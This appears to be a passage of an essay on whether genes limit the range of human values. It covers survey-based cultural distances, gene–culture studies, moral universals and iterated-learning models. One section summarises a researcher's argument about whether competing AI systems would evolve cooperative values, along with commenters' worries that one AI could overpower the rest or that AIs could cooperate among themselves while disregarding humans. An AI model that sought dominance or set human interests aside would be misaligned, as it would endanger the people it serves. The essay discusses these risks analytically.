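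Distances between particular pairs of countries also change within a decade. In *Product-Based Cultural Change*, Maystre, Olivier and colleagues (2009) found that the standard deviation of ten-year changes in these distances was almost a third of the standard deviation of the distances themselves.

### What survey distances leave out

Like heritability, FST describes how existing variation is divided, not how far values could range. If acceptance of some practice rose from 10% to 90% in every society at once, FST would be 0 before and after. So FST can be low even if the limits on values are very loose.

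FST can also be low when people disagree. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that all the distances they calculated from the United States and China are below 0.3, and take this as a sign that cultures have more in common than not. But two countries that are both split evenly over abortion have an FST of 0 on that question, even though half the people in each country disagree with the other half.

Surveys also make human values look more varied than they are, because they tend to miss the values that everyone holds. Pollsters learn little from a question that nearly everybody answers the same way, so they mostly ask about things people disagree about. If everyone gave the same answer, the numerator and denominator of the FST formula would both be 0, and the result would be undefined. Any values common to all societies would barely affect the averages.

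Other omissions have the opposite effect, so the range of values people have held over recorded history is wider than the range in the data. The World Values Survey began in 1981, long after the end of societies whose citizens publicly defended slavery or human sacrifice. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the survey may also miss some groups within countries, such as indigenous peoples.

It is also often unclear whether a survey answer reflects a value or a belief about how to achieve it. A Pakistani parent and an Australian parent may both want their children to be safe and respected, but disagree about obedience because disobedient children run different risks in the two countries. Their answers would then differ even though their deeper aims were the same. Some people may also hide their views from an interviewer, especially on subjects where the law punishes them.

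### How quickly culture changes genes

The argument from human history assumes that genes stayed much the same while values changed, which is false over long enough periods. The best-known counterexample is lactase persistence, the continued production in adults of lactase, the enzyme that digests the main sugar in milk. Most people make less lactase as they grow up and gradually lose the ability to digest this sugar, lactose. After people began to keep animals for milk, some 9,000 years ago, gene variants that keep adults producing lactase became common in several dairying populations. Different mutations produced the trait in northern Europe and in parts of Africa.

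Australian views of obedience changed by half in about four decades, much faster than even strong selection spreads a gene variant through a human population. Lactase persistence is one of the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans, yet it took thousands of years to spread, and in Europe the main variant was still rare long after dairying began. In the simplest model, a variant that gave its carriers a 5% advantage in every generation, which is very large for a human gene, would need about 94 generations, or some 2,600 years, to rise from 1% to 50% of a population. With a 2% advantage, it would need about 6,500 years.

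People also found ways to use milk without genetic change. Herders in Mongolia rely heavily on dairy foods, although most adults there lack the variants. They ferment much of the milk, and bacteria break down part of the lactose.

The lactase variants changed what adults could digest, but geneticists have not found a comparable case in which culture changed a gene's frequency and the gene then changed what people value. Lactase persistence does, however, show a weakness in arguments from low genetic FST. The genome-wide average FST between European populations is tiny, yet the lactase variant is far more common in the north than in the south. If a few genes strongly affected values, their frequencies could likewise differ between countries without much effect on the average.

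### Whether gene frequencies explain national values

Marcus and Cetin (2023), in *Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies*, studied one candidate, the gene SLC6A4. It carries the instructions for a protein that returns serotonin, a chemical messenger, to the nerve cells that released it. Two regions of the gene, 5-HTTLPR and STin2, vary from person to person. They combined 75 earlier studies covering 28,726 participants and found that the share of people with one form of STin2 ranged from 26% in Germany to 85% in Singapore.

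Marcus and Cetin then compared countries on individualism and on "monumentalism", roughly the view that a person's character is fixed and bound up with other people. Across 53 countries, environmental measures such as latitude, rainfall and income inequality explained 58.5% of the variation in monumentalism. Adding the frequencies of the gene's different forms explained a further 23.6%. The gene frequencies explained no further variation in individualism. Marcus and Cetin say their results are correlations and do not show that the gene affects values.

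The main problem with such correlations is that countries are not independent. The form of STin2 common in Singapore is also common in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where its share is between 79% and 84%. These societies also share much of their history. A gene variant common in East Asia would correlate with eating with chopsticks, even if it had no effect on how people eat. Marcus and Cetin acknowledge that differences in ancestry could explain some of their results.

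Evidence from across the genome makes this a serious possibility. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* reports that countries whose populations are genetically more distant tend to differ more in their values. Desmet and colleagues explain that related work measures genetic distance with neutral genes, on which natural selection does not act. Such genes can still predict values, because populations that separated long ago have had more time to develop different customs as well as different DNA. Researchers could therefore test the serotonin result by checking whether many neutral variants with a similar geographic pattern predict monumentalism equally well. If they did, there would be no reason to single out the serotonin gene.

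Marcus and Cetin also had no direct data on STin2 for 27 of the 53 countries, so they used figures from populations they judged genetically similar. For example, they used South Africa's figure for Nigeria and Ghana, and Sweden's for Norway and Denmark. When they left out these 27 countries, the gene's contribution rose to 48.9%. But that analysis had fewer than 30 countries and 14 explanatory variables, so the model could easily have fitted chance patterns. The form of STin2 common in East Asia had almost no correlation with monumentalism (0.07) and became a strong predictor only after the model adjusted for the other variables, so the result may depend on which variables Marcus and Cetin included.

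A pattern among countries also doesn't have to hold among individuals. Countries with many carriers could score higher on monumentalism even if carriers and non-carriers within each country gave identical answers. Comparing siblings who inherited different forms of the gene would be much more informative, because siblings have the same ancestors and usually grow up in the same home. Large studies of individuals have failed to confirm earlier reports that 5-HTTLPR affects depression, which is another reason to be cautious about claims that it shapes whole cultures.

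The 23.6% is a share of the variation between countries. If it were entirely causal, and if monumentalism resembled the average survey question, for which 7.4% of all variation lies between countries, the gene would account for less than 2% of the differences between individuals worldwide. Gene frequencies also barely change in forty years, so they cannot by themselves explain why Australians and Pakistanis, who once gave similar answers about obedience in children, came to differ so much.

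## What human cultures have in common, and why

To find values that societies share, researchers have searched ethnographies (accounts by anthropologists who lived with the people they describe), asked people in many countries to rate the same list of values, and paid people to play simple games. A value found in every society could be a sign that the human genome bounds values more tightly than their variety suggests, but it could also have a cause that has little to do with genes.

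### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several such problems. One arises when two people want the same field: they can fight over it, divide it, or leave it to whoever had it first. The researchers predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

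The study covered 60 societies, a sample that anthropologists had designed to represent the regions of the world. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from ethnographies of these societies and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of 962 such observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

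The figure of 961 out of 962 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven values, and only nine societies had any for fairness. Curry and colleagues attribute this partly to thin records, since they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs. The theory can also accommodate exceptions, because it holds that people may condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of some larger cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the paper, wondered what would refute the theory.

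The seven values also leave much open. The coding guide counted going to war for one's group and avenging a dead relative as cooperation, and described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A society could therefore hold all seven values and treat outsiders with great cruelty. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked the values, but had the impression that some put family before group and others did the reverse.

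Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words for each value, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and counted how often the words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, word counts | All 256, word counts |
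|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Word counts usually flag too many paragraphs. Among the paragraphs that people had already coded, 138 praised helping family, but the program flagged 579 and was right about only 110. The program also can't tell approval from disapproval. The study is therefore better evidence that ethnographers everywhere write about these subjects than that people everywhere hold the same views on them. Alfano and colleagues infer that the true shares are similar in the original 60 societies and the other 196 because the scores were similar.

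When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. Pashtun families in one account encourage children to steal from other houses and consider a successful theft a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and admire healers instead. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts among the seven values rather than rejections of any of them. This interpretation fits the Pashtun case, where people admire the thieves' courage, better than the !Kung case, since the !Kung's ethnographer reports that they have no ideal of the brave, aggressive man.

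### How people rank their values

Two societies that share the same values may still rank them differently. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared these rankings. People rated several dozen values as guiding principles in their own lives, and the researchers grouped the values into ten types. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations and checked the results against samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and college students from 54.

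In all three sets, benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to people one is close to) came first on average. Self-direction (independence of thought and action) and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) took the next two places, and power came last. A typical nation's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other nations, where 1 is a perfect match.

Correlations this high still leave room for large differences. Students in the United States rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm for students, and teachers in Singapore rated self-direction 1.5 below the norm for teachers. Two nations can both value kindness more than power but differ sharply on how much strangers matter. People may also rate themselves as kinder than they are. However, Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence that the ratings predict behaviour such as voting, and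 that in Finland and Israel the ratings do not reflect a wish to look good.

Black African samples ranked values in a different order, with conformity first and unusually little weight on self-direction. The average correlation for African students was only 0.73. These respondents grew up in households that averaged more than ten people, and Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this is the cause, because so many people can hardly live together without obeying shared rules. Answers were also less reliable in a few of the samples, including those from Uganda and Nigeria.

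### How people divide money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about their own money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer. University students rarely play this way. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) point out in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that experiments on students cannot show whether the pattern is universal or specific to the culture the students share.

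Henrich's team therefore ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. According to *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an early report of the results, the selfish model failed in every society, but behaviour varied more than in any earlier cross-cultural research. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half in Lamalera, the Indonesian whaling community. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt. Groups cooperated more in the games if they bought and sold more in markets and gained more from working together in daily life.

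The games show what no society does, which is a weaker finding than a rule that all societies follow. A high offer can also be selfish if the player making it expects the other to refuse a low one. Refusals are harder to explain by self-interest, because the person who refuses gives up money.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a similar mixture of agreement and variation. They collected 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In every country, people approved more of diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person than of pushing someone in front of it. The strength of this preference varied substantially between countries.

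### The kibbutz and the family

Shared values are stronger evidence of an inherited disposition when they survive an attempt to eliminate them. The kibbutzim, Israeli communities that held property in common, made such an attempt. For much of the 20th century, most of them raised children in communal houses, where the children slept apart from their parents and saw them for a few hours a day. Founders hoped this would free women to work and make members more equal. Parents gradually took their children home, and by the end of the 1990s communal sleeping had practically disappeared.

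The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who studied one kibbutz in the 1950s and returned in the 1970s, came to believe that human dispositions older than any culture had drawn women back to family life. Other explanations are plausible. The early kibbutzim were poor and sometimes under attack, so housing the children in a single guarded building was practical, but the need for it faded as the kibbutzim became safer and richer. Kibbutz members were also a small minority in a country where most children lived with their parents. Communal housing for children lasted more than one generation, so whatever disposition opposed it was not strong enough to prevent it.

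The kibbutz also tested E. O. Wilson's claim, which goes back to the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck, that children who share a household in their early years rarely desire each other as adults. If the claim is right, it should also apply to unrelated children who shared a communal house. Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that none of 2,769 marriages among second-generation adults were between members of the same peer group, and that the avoidance was voluntary. His abstract appears in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations.

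How surprising this is depends on how many other partners were available. Suppose each person had five possible partners in the peer group. If there were 1,000 suitable partners altogether and people chose at random, we would expect about 14 of the 2,769 marriages to be within a peer group, and a count of zero would be very unlikely. With 10,000 suitable partners, we would expect about 1.4, and zero would occur a quarter of the time.

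People may also avoid marrying someone they find attractive. The sociologist Eran Shor (2012) describes pressure from parents, teachers and the peer group itself against sexual relationships, often especially those between members of the same group. Shor and a colleague had earlier interviewed people who grew up in such groups and found that attraction to peers was quite common and aversion rare, which suggests that social pressure explains much of the avoidance.

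In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry, so custom there encouraged the kind of marriage that kibbutz children avoided. According to a Pearson textbook, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf and others found that couples who grew up together had fewer children than other couples and were more likely to have affairs and to divorce. This is better evidence of a disposition than the kibbutz marriages are, because no taboo kept the couples apart. The main weakness is that adopted daughters often came from poor families and were sometimes treated harshly, which could also have harmed their marriages. The custom lasted for generations, so the disposition made these marriages less successful but did not prevent them.

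### Three explanations of a universal

A value could be present in every society because people inherit a disposition that favours it. It could also be a good solution to a problem that all societies face, so people keep reinventing it. Or societies could have received it from a common ancestral culture or borrowed it from one another.

The researchers who studied cooperation do not choose among these explanations. Alfano and colleagues say their theory does not depend on whether innate feelings, inherited customs or institutions bring about cooperation. Schwartz and Bardi appeal to both human nature and the needs of a working society. They argue that groups must above all keep their members on good terms. This would explain why people rank benevolence first and power, which often involves exploiting others, last.

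In anthropology, Galton's problem is the difficulty of telling whether societies share a trait through common descent or independent invention. If 60 societies all learned a rule from one ancestor, they count as one piece of evidence, not 60. Schwartz and Bardi reasoned that if values had spread between neighbours, a nation's values should resemble those of its region more closely than those of the world as a whole. This was true in Africa, where the correlation for students rose from 0.73 with the world to 0.94 with the region. In the other four regions they tested, the gain averaged only 0.01.

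Their test can't detect influences that reached every region, such as modern schooling, or a value that the first people to leave Africa took with them. But copying alone is unlikely to have preserved such a value in every branch of humanity for tens of thousands of years, given that support for obedience in children halved in Australia within about four decades. Either a disposition or a recurring need must have kept it in place.

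Researchers can distinguish an inherited disposition from a response to a recurring need by looking at places where the need is absent. A value that only solves a problem should fade when the problem goes away, whereas an inherited disposition should last much longer. The results of the ultimatum games suggest that social conditions matter, because cooperation rose with the rewards for it. The Taiwanese marriages suggest a disposition, because the partners were not close relatives, so their children faced none of the usual risks of inbreeding. Infants also provide evidence, since a preference that appears before anyone could have taught it is unlikely to be cultural. Bloom says that even the youngest babies researchers can test react against hitting.

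The first two explanations can both be true of one value, because natural selection could have produced a disposition in response to a recurring problem. Universality also doesn't show how strong a disposition is. Even a weak bias might make a value universal if enough generations pass it on, but so might an outer limit, a pull back after disturbance, or a fixed rule.

### Cooperation without human genes

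If some shared values are solutions to common problems, beings without human genes might arrive at them too. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument in a December 2025 keynote about a future in which many AI systems compete. He argued that human values themselves came out of fierce competition, in response to the common fear that competition among AIs would destroy every value except the pursuit of power. A group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight alone, but it must stop its members from cheating. On this view, kindness and friendship encourage cooperation, anger helps to punish cheats, and ideas such as duty and justice are later refinements that societies teach.

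Millidge lists six conditions for values like these to evolve, and describes several ways in which AI systems might not meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains for both sides | Cooperation pays | Systems with a single goal each might have little to trade |
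| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to deter it | Systems might read each other's internal states, which would make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Agents that meet again have reason to cooperate | Their memories might be better than people's |
| Good communication | Agents can reach agreements | They might share information much faster |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save calculation | They might work out each time whether cheating pays |

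AI systems might also merge, and then there would be no separate agents to cooperate. Some of these differences would lead AI systems to cooperate more than people do, but with less need for the values that support cooperation among humans.

Several people who commented on the transcript thought Millidge expected too much convergence. One argued that evolution could have given tool-using social animals drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another objected that even if machines felt trust and affection for one another, they might not feel the same toward humans. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species, which have far less power than we do.

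The most detailed objection was about motives. A person can value a friend for the friend's own sake, or act like a friend because it is useful. The commenter thought friendliness of the second kind would be fragile, since even ordinary people drop a habit as soon as it stops serving them. If competition produces only this kind, former allies will betray one another when circumstances change. Millidge partly conceded, agreeing that competition does not always produce goodness, and that a tendency toward cooperation need not include humans or lead to values people would recognise as good.

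Millidge points to affection, play and curiosity in pets and other mammals as signs that these drives are not specifically human. But mammals inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors, so Galton's problem applies to species as well as to societies. Social insects are a more independent example. They cooperate on a huge scale, yet the moral code Wilson imagined for termites included eating the sick, so competition may often lead to cooperation without leading to the same values.

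### The problem of having one genome to observe

The human studies include many societies, but the people in all of them have nearly the same genome. So if a value is missing everywhere, or an experiment such as the kibbutz fails, researchers cannot tell whether people with a different genome would have done otherwise. To isolate the effect of a genome, they would have to give different species the same upbringing.

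A few psychologists have tried this with apes. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua at first learned to follow spoken requests faster than the boy, but she never began to talk. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki from infancy and trained her intensively to speak, but she learned to say only about four words. Other trainers then taught apes more than a hundred hand signs, so part of the difficulty lay in producing speech rather than learning words. Even so, no ape has learned to use language as a young child does, while almost every child learns it without special training.

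These experiments involved very few animals, raised largely without others of their own kind, and mostly studied language rather than values. Experiments that gave chimpanzees versions of the ultimatum game have had conflicting results. In a 2007 experiment by Keith Jensen and colleagues, chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, as the selfish model predicts. In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues found that chimpanzees chose more equal splits when they needed a partner's agreement. Neither ultimatum-game experiment compared chimpanzees and children with the same upbringing.

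The ape experiments, however, show a weakness in inferring loose bounds from varied values. Wild chimpanzee communities differ in their tools and grooming customs. An observer who could compare them only with one another might conclude that chimpanzee genes leave culture largely free, and would have no reason to suspect that those genes prevent chimpanzees from learning human language. People discovered that limit only because they had a language to try to teach them. Similarly, people have compared human societies only with one another, and no other species has tried to teach human children a value that humans may be unable to hold.

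## How an inherited bias shapes what a group ends up valuing

In a mathematical model, researchers can set an inherited bias to any strength, let simulated learners teach one another for many generations, and compare the bias with the result. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a human society, which would require changing its genome. Because the result depends heavily on how the learners learn, a strong bias can coexist with lasting disagreement, while a bias too weak to notice in any one person can produce near unanimity. The variety of human values alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly genes favour some of them.

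### A chain of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output and then produces output for the next. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model to study how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when the learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. Each learner has a prior, the probability it gives to each option before seeing evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given option is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each option, and rescaling so the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the evidence.

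The prior represents the inherited bias. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting an option. They warn against treating it as purely innate, because it includes everything that makes an option easier or harder to learn, such as knowledge of other subjects or a limited memory.

Suppose that children in a village are working out how a decent person answers an insult. The possible values are restraint (letting it pass) and retaliation. Every child has a prior of 0.6 for restraint. Each child sees one adult respond to one insult. With probability e, the adult acts out of character and the response points to the wrong value. The child knows e.

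Let e be 0.1. A child who sees restraint calculates:

P(restraint) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

A child who sees retaliation calculates:

P(restraint) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14

The child must then settle on one value. Suppose children sample from the posterior, so that a child who saw restraint adopts it 93% of the time and a child who saw retaliation adopts restraint 14% of the time. The chance that a value changes between adult and child is then:

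- from retaliation to restraint: 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0.222
- from restraint to retaliation: 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.86 ≈ 0.148

Over many generations the chain approaches its stationary distribution, the set of probabilities that one more generation leaves unchanged. If x is the long-run probability of restraint, switches away from restraint must balance switches toward it, so 0.148x = 0.222(1 − x). This gives x = 0.6, which equals the prior.

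The same is true for any e between 0 and 1. Let m = 0.6(1 − e) + 0.4e and k = e(1 − e) / [m(1 − m)]. The chance of changing to restraint is 0.6k and the chance of changing to retaliation is 0.4k, so k cancels and restraint ends at 60%. Griffiths and Kalish proved the general result for any number of options and any amount of evidence. They explain it intuitively by noting that the starting point is a single piece of information, whereas the prior affects every generation. The exceptions here are e = 0 and e = 1, when children can infer the adult's value with certainty, so nobody changes.

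### How long a starting point lasts

The noise does affect how quickly the influence of the chain's starting point fades. Each generation, the gap between the current probability of restraint and 60% is multiplied by 1 − k. With e = 0.1 this factor is about 0.63, so the gap halves roughly every 1.5 generations. A chain that starts with retaliation has a 22% chance of restraint after one generation, 45% after three and 59% after ten.

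If adults almost never act out of character, the effect of the starting point lasts much longer. With e = 0.01 the gap takes about 16 generations to halve, and with e = 0.001 it takes about 166, which is more than 4,000 years at 25 years per generation. Two societies with the same inherited bias could then hold different values throughout recorded history only because they started differently.

Griffiths and Kalish also extended their result from chains to very large populations in which each child learns from one randomly chosen adult. In the village, 60% would end up favouring restraint and 40% retaliation, and the split would persist even though every child had the same prior. Some of the disagreement that surveys find within countries could arise this way, without any difference in genes or social background.

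### Learners who pick the likelier value

Now suppose that children always adopt the value with the higher posterior probability. With e = 0.1, the posterior probability of restraint is 0.93 for a child who sees restraint and 0.14 for a child who sees retaliation, so every child adopts the value it sees. The chance of a change is 0.1 in both directions, so restraint ends at 50%, as if the children had no bias.

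With e = 0.45, a child who sees retaliation still gives restraint a probability of 0.27 / 0.49, or about 0.55. Every child therefore adopts restraint whatever it sees, so the share holding it is 100% from the next generation on. In general, what a child sees has no effect on which value it adopts once the prior for restraint exceeds 1 − e.

| Prior for restraint | Long-run restraint if children sample | If they pick the likelier value, e = 0.1 | If they pick the likelier value, e = 0.45 |
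|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A long-run share of 50% could therefore come from children with almost no bias or from children with a prior of 0.8.

A weak bias can also look like a strong one. Suppose that half of the children learn nothing from their one observation, perhaps because nobody insulted the adult that day. Children who pick the likelier value then choose restraint, because the prior favors it. With e = 0.1, the child of a retaliating adult changes to restraint with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the child of a restrained adult changes to retaliation with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The restrained share of the group settles at 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92%, for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. Children who sample would reach that share only with a prior of 0.92.

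Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied this kind of amplification in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007). Their learners had a prior that favoured regular languages, in which the same rule expresses every meaning, over languages full of exceptions. Kirby reports in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017) that the languages became far more regular than the prior alone would suggest. The learners needed some bias toward regularity, but its strength did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended instead on how many examples each generation saw, and fewer examples led to more regular languages.

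It is unclear whether people are more like samplers or like learners who pick the more likely option. Griffiths and Kalish point out that in many experiments people choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right, which is closer to sampling, but they say this hasn't been studied in depth for language. People may also use different strategies for different questions, such as guessing casually at the meaning of a new word but thinking hard about whether to avenge a brother.

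### Why identical learners can form different groups

Most children learn from several adults. Smith's *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (2009) showed that this changes the outcome even if every learner samples a grammar from its posterior. In one version of the model, learners gave one of two grammars a prior probability of 0.6. Each learner saw three utterances from randomly chosen members of the previous generation, with a 5% chance of error in each. If more than 44.65% of the population started with the favoured grammar, its share rose to about 98%. If less than that did, the other grammar took over.

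This happens because learners treat mixed evidence as if it all came from one grammar. If a learner hears two utterances from the favoured grammar and one from its rival, the majority is only 2 to 1, but a learner who assumes a single source counts the evidence as 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Majorities therefore grow, and the strength of the prior has little effect on how common the favoured grammar becomes. Starting from an even split, a prior of 0.51 took the favoured grammar to 97.8%, and a prior of 0.9 took it to 99.3%.

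Smith concludes that it may be unsafe to infer learners' biases from the range of languages in the world. But he acknowledges that learners who realised their teachers might disagree could behave differently, and perhaps end up with a mixture of languages that matches the prior again.

Smith compares this behaviour to conformist transmission, a tendency to adopt the majority's practice more often than random copying would produce. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled it in 1985. In a simple version, each child looks at three randomly chosen adults. If all three agree, the child copies them. If they disagree, a child who copied one at random would have a one-third chance of adopting restraint when one adult favoured it and a two-thirds chance when two did. Conformity, D, lowers the smaller chance and raises the larger one, each by D/3. An inherited bias toward restraint, B, raises both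 by B/3. With D = 0.2 and B = 0.05, the chances become 28% and 75%.

If p is the share of adults who favour restraint, adding up the possible groups of three gives the share in the next generation:

p' = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) + B]

The share stays the same at 0, at 1, or when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens at p = ½ − B/(2D). For D = 0.2 and B = 0.05, this threshold is 0.375. Restraint spreads each generation when the share is above the threshold and declines when it is below. With the villagers' genes, bias and conformity held the same throughout, a village that starts at 45% passes 99% after 33 generations, while one that starts at 30% falls below 1% after 38.

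For the two villages, FST (the share of variation that lies between groups) starts at only 0.024 and ends close to 1. An observer who arrived at the end might conclude that inherited bias had no influence, although it had lowered the threshold from 50% to 37.5%. If B were greater than D, the threshold would be below zero, and restraint would spread from any starting share above zero until only restraint survived.

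The model also helps explain why it is hard to test whether genes pull a society's values back after a disturbance. Suppose everyone in a village favours restraint until a war breaks out. If the war reduces the share who favour it to 40%, the share will recover. If the war reduces it to 35%, restraint will disappear, even if peace returns at once. Whether historians find a tendency to return would therefore depend on the size of the disturbances they study.

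### Chains of people naming colours

Experiments can show whether people's real biases lead different chains of learners to the same result. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, tested this with invented colour words. Languages with few colour words tend to divide colours in similar ways. For example, a language with three usually has one for light colours, one for dark and one for reddish.

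Each participant saw a sample of colours with made-up names and then named all 330 colours in the set. The next participant learned from a sample of those answers. There were 30 chains of 13 people, and each chain had two to six names. Twenty chains began with names assigned to colours at random, and the other ten began with simple divisions of the colours by hue or by lightness.

The random systems quickly became orderly. The researchers compared them with the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies named the same colours. From the fourth generation on, a statistical test did not show the invented systems to be further, on average, from the surveyed languages than those languages were from one another. The match became worse when the researchers shifted the invented categories along the range of hues, so tidiness alone did not explain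 it.

All the participants spoke English, so the chains might have been reproducing English colour categories. In a control experiment, nine people sorted the colours using six English words, and their answers were much more like one another than like the systems from the chains. This makes simple copying of English unlikely. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need speakers of many languages to separate shared human biases from the effects of already knowing a language.

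Unlike members of a real community, participants in the experiment also could not choose whom to learn from, and they never used the words to talk to each other. In *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015) simulated groups whose members do talk. In each round, a speaker names one of several colours in view and a listener guesses which one it is. Both then adjust their categories. All members share the human eye's limits on telling similar hues apart.

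Many such groups together reproduce the statistical pattern in the World Color Survey, but a single group can end up far from it. Early rounds establish arbitrary conventions, which persist and influence later ones. After about 10,000 rounds per speaker, the members of a group agree almost completely, and their categories stay stable until about a million rounds. The pattern in real languages is also only a tendency. Baronchelli and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which colour categories were 1.14 times as scattered in artificially shuffled languages as in real ones.

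### How selection can leave a bias weak

So far the bias has been fixed, but over long periods natural selection could change it. Kirby describes a model he published with Bill Thompson and Kenny Smith in 2016. Its simulated people learn one of two types of language from the previous generation. Many genes, each with a small effect, set each person's prior, which can range from indifference between the types to an inability to learn one of them. People whose language matches that of others in their generation have more offspring. Mutation tends to mix the genes, which pulls the prior back toward indifference.

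In one run, the first generation could learn only Type 1, and in another it had no preference between Type 1 and Type 0. Both runs began with slightly more Type 1 than Type 0 in the surrounding culture, and both ended with nearly everyone speaking Type 1 but having only an extremely weak inherited preference for it.

Cultural transmission explains both parts of this result. It amplifies small biases, so even a slight preference for the common language helps people fit in, and selection favours that preference. But once a weak preference is enough to make almost everyone speak Type 1, a stronger one brings no further advantage, so mutation can weaken it. When Thompson and colleagues removed cultural learning, so that genes alone determined each person's language, strong constraints did evolve.

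Some universal human values might therefore rest on weak biases, but the model does not show that they do. People in the model benefit only from speaking like their neighbours, whereas a value can also directly affect how many children people have. A preference for celibacy, for example, would reduce that number even in a village where everybody shared it. The result also depends on amplification. If people sampled and each learned from one other person, a stronger bias would make the population more uniform, and selection could favour it.

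A bias can also be strong for reasons unrelated to the trait it affects. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, argue that selection for language is unlikely to have produced strong constraints specific to language. They allow that strong general biases, which evolved for another purpose or follow from how minds work, could still affect language. Similarly, a strong aversion to pain could influence moral codes even if selection never acted on morality.

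### Whether values behave like languages and colours

Most of this evidence concerns language and categories. The abstract of *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) lists cultural norms alongside languages as things that people can learn only from others who learned them in the same way, but the experiment tested only how people learn a mathematical relationship between two quantities. Each participant learned from the previous person's answers, and the chains of learners settled on relationships that reflected people's learning biases.

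Values differ from words in ways that could change the outcome. People rarely care which sound means "red", as long as others use it too, but they often care which moral rule their village follows, because some people gain from it and others lose. A poor family might reject a rule that favours landlords even if everyone around them accepts it. People also punish those who break norms, which could make a minority value disappear faster than learning alone would. Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded such pressures, so they did not measure how strong these are.

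What a group ends up with also depends on how people use what they learn. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) reviews experiments in which people learned invented names for objects. When each person only had to memorise the names and pass them on, the languages lost words until many objects shared one name. When pairs also had to communicate, and new pairs learned from them, the languages developed reusable parts that distinguished the objects. Similarly, a moral code might shrink to a few slogans if people only recite it, but keep its exceptions if they use it to settle disputes.

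How people pass something on can matter as much as what they pass on. In another experiment that Kirby describes, people copied an abstract drawing and passed the copy on. The drawings became steadily simpler when each person drew from memory, but when the original stayed in view, they changed and remained just as complex. If the same is true of values, a community that consults written laws may keep complicated rules longer than one that relies on memory.

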